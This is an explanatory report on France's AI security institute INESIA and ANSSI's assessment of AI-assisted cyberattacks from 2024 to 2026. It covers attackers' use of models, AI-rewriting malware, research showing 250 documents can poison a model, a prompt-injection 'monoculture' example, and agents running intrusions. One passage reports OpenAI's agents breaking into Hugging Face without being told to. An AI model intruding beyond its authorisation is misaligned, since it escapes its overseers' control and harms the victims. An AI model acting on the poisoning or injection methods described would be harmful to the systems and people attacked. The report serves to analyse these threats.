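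The double steering also has a drawback. The DGE exists to help French business, and the government wants INESIA to encourage the use of AI as well as examine its risks. These aims can conflict when a test finds a problem with a product, and INESIA has no legal independence to protect a result that a ministry would prefer not to see. The SGDSN's involvement partly offsets this, since it is responsible for national security.

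In November 2025, the Cour des comptes (2025), France's national audit court, criticised the governance of national AI policy as a whole, finding that it had remained complex despite some improvements and several examples of successful coordination. INESIA could be an example of either the coordination or the complexity, because it gives four bodies a common programme but adds another layer of coordination between them.

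Pressure to work faster grew in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a note published in June by CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, described reactions ranging from panic to denial and urged organisations not to panic. It also called for Europe to move faster in creating a public-private network for evaluating AI models, built around INESIA and Europe's leading AI laboratories. Such a network would give INESIA more expertise and computing power, but the laboratories would be helping to build the system that evaluates their own models.

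LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reported on 1 October that Inria was launching a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. Loupia's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (2026) noted that companies' security obligations still depended on the pending NIS 2 bill.

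INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its inauguration. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented the work as part of a French attempt to gain influence in AI safety while the country remains far behind the United States and China in building models. The publication gives the government an answer to critics who wanted INESIA to produce something, but the pace is harder to defend because developers now release major new models every few months.

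## How attackers use AI, and Strubel's view of the threat, 2024 to 2026

While INESIA was getting started, ANSSI was also studying how attackers used AI. Its incident response team, CERT-FR, published a review of 2025, *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, on 4 February 2026. The review covers only generative AI. Much of its evidence comes from companies such as Google and Microsoft, which can see how people use their models, whereas ANSSI mostly sees the resulting attacks.

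### The 2026 threat report

Attackers used generative AI throughout their attacks, from choosing victims to sorting stolen files. A group linked to Iran reportedly used Google's Gemini to research experts and organisations, and Lazarus, a North Korean group, created fake companies and employees on social media. Ukraine's cyber defence service said Russian operators had used AI to search large quantities of stolen data for anything useful. ANSSI's investigators several times found websites that looked AI-generated. The sites seemed legitimate but hosted malicious code or collected technical details about visitors to help the attackers choose targets.

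Some developers have built AI into malicious software. Google identified a program called Promptflux, which can use Gemini to rewrite its entire source code every hour to avoid detection. Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, prototype ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files for money) that uses a model to write some of its code while it runs. ANSSI notes that such programs suggest their developers are fairly sophisticated, so they are poor evidence that AI turns beginners into experts.

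Finding new flaws with AI was harder. ANSSI cites tests of about fifty models in which only three produced a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and only after many hours. Defenders were doing better. In June 2025 XBOW, an automated system that scans web applications, submitted hundreds of flaws to programmes that reward such reports. ANSSI thought attackers might benefit from these advances, but acknowledged that it is hard to judge attackers' progress from their attacks alone.

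The most capable groups treat AI as one more general-purpose tool. They use it to write deceptive messages in several languages, research targets faster and produce code with no recognisable signature. Less experienced attackers learn by asking it technical questions. Google said that at least 42 state-linked groups had used Gemini in 2023 and 2024: twenty linked to China, ten to Iran, nine to North Korea and three to Russia. Criminals can also buy models without safeguards, such as WormGPT, for about a hundred dollars a month. ANSSI concludes that AI lets all these attackers work faster and therefore on a larger scale.

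ANSSI knew of no incident in which someone had poisoned a generative model's training data. It did report research by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model, however much other data the model learned from. A larger training set therefore does not protect a model the way it would if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data. One person could write 250 documents, but would still have to get them into the training data and past the developer's filters.

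Criminals had already compromised more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023 and resold them. Attackers had also published malicious software packages under the names of nonexistent packages that coding assistants had recommended.

The report contains three negative findings, which describe the position in February 2026:

- ANSSI knew of no AI-assisted cyberattack against a French target.
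- ANSSI had not itself identified an AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack alone.
- There was no confirmed case of attackers exploiting a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw that nobody had yet published or patched) that generative AI had found.

The first finding fits poorly with the AI-generated websites in ANSSI's own investigations, unless the victims were abroad or ANSSI counts an attack as AI-assisted only when AI plays a larger part. ANSSI also thought it plausible that skilled attackers would fully or almost fully automate an attack in the short or medium term.

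### Strubel's argument, 2024 to October 2026

ANSSI had already set out its general position in the 2024 guide and the joint analysis of February 2025. Strubel tends to start with who is attacking. At a 2025 Assemblée nationale hearing on the Russian cyber threat, he began with France's decision to blame several attacks on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It was the first time France had made such an accusation officially and on its own.

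He took the same approach at the hearing of 13 May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). He divided attackers into states, criminals and hacktivists, the last of whom mainly want publicity. He described ANSSI's stable count of incidents as a high plateau. Within that total, data thefts rose by about 50% between 2024 and 2025, partly because criminals find them simpler than ransomware. About 60% of the claimed thefts ANSSI examined in 2025 were bluffs, but its staff had to check every claim.

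Strubel mentioned AI when explaining why the situation could get worse. He said that it accelerated existing trends by making flaws easier to find and exploit, but did not bring a complete break. Although he claimed that AI creates no new kind of threat, he expected a significant increase in incidents in the coming years.

He also warned that AI is a source of weakness, because organisations are deploying it widely and very quickly without the security guarantees they have for ordinary software. If most of them use the same few models, Strubel said, the result could be a "monoculture" with structural flaws that might only show up later. For example, if hospitals, banks and town councils all built their assistants on one model, an attacker who found wording that made the model ignore its instructions could try it on all of them.

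Monoculture is an old worry in computing, but it also has advantages. Many researchers examine a popular model, and one correction by its developer can protect every customer. An organisation that uses several models also has more to secure. But a developer can't always correct a model as precisely as a programmer fixes a line of code, so a shared flaw may last longer. This part of Strubel's argument is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI only speeds up existing threats, because it concerns simultaneous failures in organisations that otherwise have little in common.

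Strubel told deputies that the number of newly identified vulnerabilities worldwide could reach 50,000 in a year, and that attackers exploited about 30% of them within 24 hours of publication. His main practical conclusion was that systems should therefore be able to tolerate unpatched flaws.

The 30% figure is probably a slip. Taken literally, it would mean that attackers exploit 15,000 flaws a year within a day of publication. Later in the hearing, a deputy, Antoine Valentin, cited ANSSI's report, according to which 29% of the vulnerabilities *exploited* in 2025 were exploited on the day of publication or earlier. That is a share of a much smaller number, since attackers never use most published flaws.

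The correction makes patching look less hopeless, because an organisation can concentrate on the flaws that attackers use. It also strengthens the case for tolerant systems. A security team cannot patch a flaw that attackers exploit before anyone publishes it, but it can stop an intruder who breaks into a public website from reaching the payroll server.

Many attackers can use known flaws or default passwords instead of finding new flaws. According to Valentin, more than 6,200 systems were still exposed to vulnerabilities known since 2023 or 2024 at the end of 2025. Strubel described small hydroelectric plants whose owners had connected them directly to the internet and never changed default passwords such as "1-1-1-1".

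In September, Clapaud's *UECC 2026* (2026) reported that ANSSI had called the summer "horrible". The industry met in Monaco in October for the annual Assises de la cybersécurité conference, and Clapaud's *Assises de la sécurité 2026* (2026) concluded that a return to basics was needed after recent data thefts from the state and companies.

Strubel told the conference that AI makes ANSSI's job harder. He called it a "force multiplier" but said it would not make impossible attacks possible. The remark appears in Le Fil IA's *Comment les agents IA bouleversent la cybersécurité, défensive et offensive* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article that the French technology site Next published on 9 October. Bertrand Le Piolot, head of cybersecurity at the gambling company FDJ United, agreed that the methods were not new, though they had become faster and more autonomous. Speakers also said that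 defensive AI is expensive, which gives attackers an advantage and leaves smaller organisations behind.

### Mythos and attacks run by agents

The argument that the threat changed in kind in 2026 starts with Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, the month of Strubel's hearing, Campus Cyber (2026) wrote that the threat from offensive AI had until then been "essentially virtual", in part because attacks attributed to AI were still a marginal share of reported incidents. It said that nobody would have the right to be surprised after Mythos, and it saw the publicity as a chance for the industry to grasp quickly what AI meant for security. In February, ANSSI had found most generative AI systems too unstable and limited to find zero-day vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, an assessment that Mythos made out of date within three months.

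*IA & cybersécurité*, by the advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), describes the balance between attack and defence as never stable. When people began to encrypt their communications on a large scale in the 1990s, for example, attackers looked for ways round the encryption. Strubel gives a similar account of continual adaptation, but the council also expects AI's consequences to be major and lasting.

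*Agents IA*, a Microsoft note by Foissey, describes an espionage campaign in late 2025 that Anthropic analysed. The attackers misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target nearly 30 organisations in different countries. AI carried out most of the technical actions, including reconnaissance, breaking in and stealing data. People had set up the campaign, so it is consistent with ANSSI's later statement, in its February report, that it had not identified a fully autonomous system.

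Claessens (2026) reported in *Les hackers passent un cap* that by September 2026 criminals had also begun to hand parts of their operations to agents that work almost without supervision. She writes that this does not revolutionise attack techniques but could make them much faster, which supports Strubel's view. On the same day, Marchive (2026) argued in *L'avènement de l'IA agentique dans le cycle d'attaque* that a threshold had been crossed, because automated attacks leave defenders far less time to react.

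The best-known example is Artex, an AI-based security tool that criminals have repurposed. According to Marchive's *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (2026), the wave of attacks using such tools began in Asia in September and was still spreading on 1 December, though the situation was not hopeless. Le Fil IA's *Artex et les autres* (2026), an AI-written summary of a ZDNET article, lists South Korean banks, the European Commission and several American intelligence agencies among the victims. It also reports an FBI warning that some intrusions go from initial targeting to privileged access, such as administrator rights, in less than three hours.

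Removing Artex would not solve the problem. GitGuardian, a French security company, has counted nearly thirty offensive AI tools of this type, ranging from research prototypes to systems for attacking whole networks.

Events in October also showed how much AI companies depend on one another. *L'IA a bouleversé la cybersécurité* (Le Fil IA, 2026) summarises an interview with The Verge in which Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, described a chain of attacks. Attackers broke into Fireworks, which provides AI services, and stole access keys that let them into the coding company Cursor. They then distributed a malicious plugin to about 5,000 companies. This is related to Strubel's concern about monoculture, but the attackers exploited a shared supplier rather than a flaw in a shared model. Stamos said that attacks amplified by AI had largely overwhelmed the security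 industry. His employer competes with Cursor, but his account of exhausted security teams matches what French officials were saying.

An intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raised a different problem. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, it does not belong to any of Strubel's three groups of attackers, and deterrence or arrests will not stop it. In *Le scénario catastrophe d'une IA qui pirate un pays entier*, Boero (2026) asked six experts how far an agent could go alone. The headline quotes the answer that "technically, nothing prevents" an AI from hacking a whole country, but a possibility in principle is weak evidence about what agents can do now.

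These events have made the February findings outdated to different degrees. The finding about autonomous systems is the most outdated, since agents now run most of an attack in ordinary criminal use. The finding about French targets is also out of date. At Monaco, General Patrick Touak, who heads the interior ministry's cyber command, said he was astonished at how quickly AI had multiplied attacks. His general remark is weaker evidence than an identified victim would be. Mythos made the third finding much less reassuring, but a model's ability to find zero-day vulnerabilities does not prove that criminals have exploited one it found. Investigators may struggle to confirm such a case, because they usually cannot tell from an exploit how its author discovered the flaw.

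Strubel's Monaco remark is difficult to test, because any attack that succeeds was possible. A fairer test is whether AI lets attackers defeat systems that follow good existing practice. Much of what happened in 2026, such as the use of stolen keys, does not meet that test, and ordinary measures would still help. Strubel's claim is weaker if "impossible" means impossible for a particular attacker. At the May hearing he mentioned suspects as young as fifteen. Most teenagers in 2020 could not have carried out the attacks that a state's hackers could, but a capable AI agent could enable them to. A hospital would then face many more potential attackers, even though the techniques were old.

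### The opinion on AI and cryptography

In December the debate moved from software flaws to mathematics. On 1 December, Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the world is adopting it because a powerful quantum computer could break several current methods. ANSSI issued its opinion on 4 December, amid what it called spectacular advances by AI models in mathematics.

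ANSSI mainly concludes that the results appear to have no immediate practical effect. One result is an attack on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. Three American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA, rely on these lattices. The attack would require more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. (ANSSI's web page omits the superscript and prints "21000".) ANSSI compares this number with the estimated 2²⁵⁶ electrons in the universe. Even if every electron could carry out operations, each would have to perform 2⁷⁴⁴, a number with 224 digits.

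The attack therefore requires much more computing power than the best known attacks. ANSSI still considers it a theoretical advance because it uses familiar mathematical tools in a new way, and other researchers may improve on it. Anthropic's other results were good news for defenders because they strengthen confidence in unstructured lattices, which the standard FrodoKEM uses. A group of cryptographers who saw the papers about two weeks before publication reached similar conclusions, and their recommendations matched advice ANSSI had given for years.

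ANSSI wants organisations to move all sensitive systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and to deploy no new product without it after that date. Strubel had discussed a later date, 2035, in his June interview with Clubic. From 2027, ANSSI will qualify the most critical products only if their suppliers take the quantum threat into account. The same requirement will apply to all other products from 2028.

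The opinion also recommends hybrid cryptography, which combines an established method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. It advises organisations to favour standards based on different mathematical problems and to be able to replace a method during a product's life. Strubel recommended the same engineering approach to deputies in May, as a hybrid system can tolerate a flaw in one part and varied standards avoid reliance on a single type of mathematical problem.

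If AI found a practical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, however, that would be the hardest case for his claim. A company can patch a programming error or cancel a stolen key, but this attack would defeat even perfect implementations. Attackers could also read messages they had recorded years earlier, wherever ML-KEM was the only protection. Cryptographers call a method secure when breaking it would take an unrealistic amount of computing, so the discovery would make an impossible attack possible in a fairly literal sense.

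The timing of a break in a cipher matters a great deal, because a state needs years to replace its cryptography. AI could therefore make a difference even if, as Strubel could reply, mathematicians broke ciphers long before AI and it would only help them do it sooner. A weakness that researchers would otherwise have found in 2045 might affect few important systems by then, whereas the same discovery in 2028 could expose most of them. ANSSI is more cautious on this point in its opinion than Strubel was in his Monaco remark. The agency considers it probable that some of the cryptography people rely on will become weaker, and names better AI models as one possible cause, alongside quantum computers and academic research.
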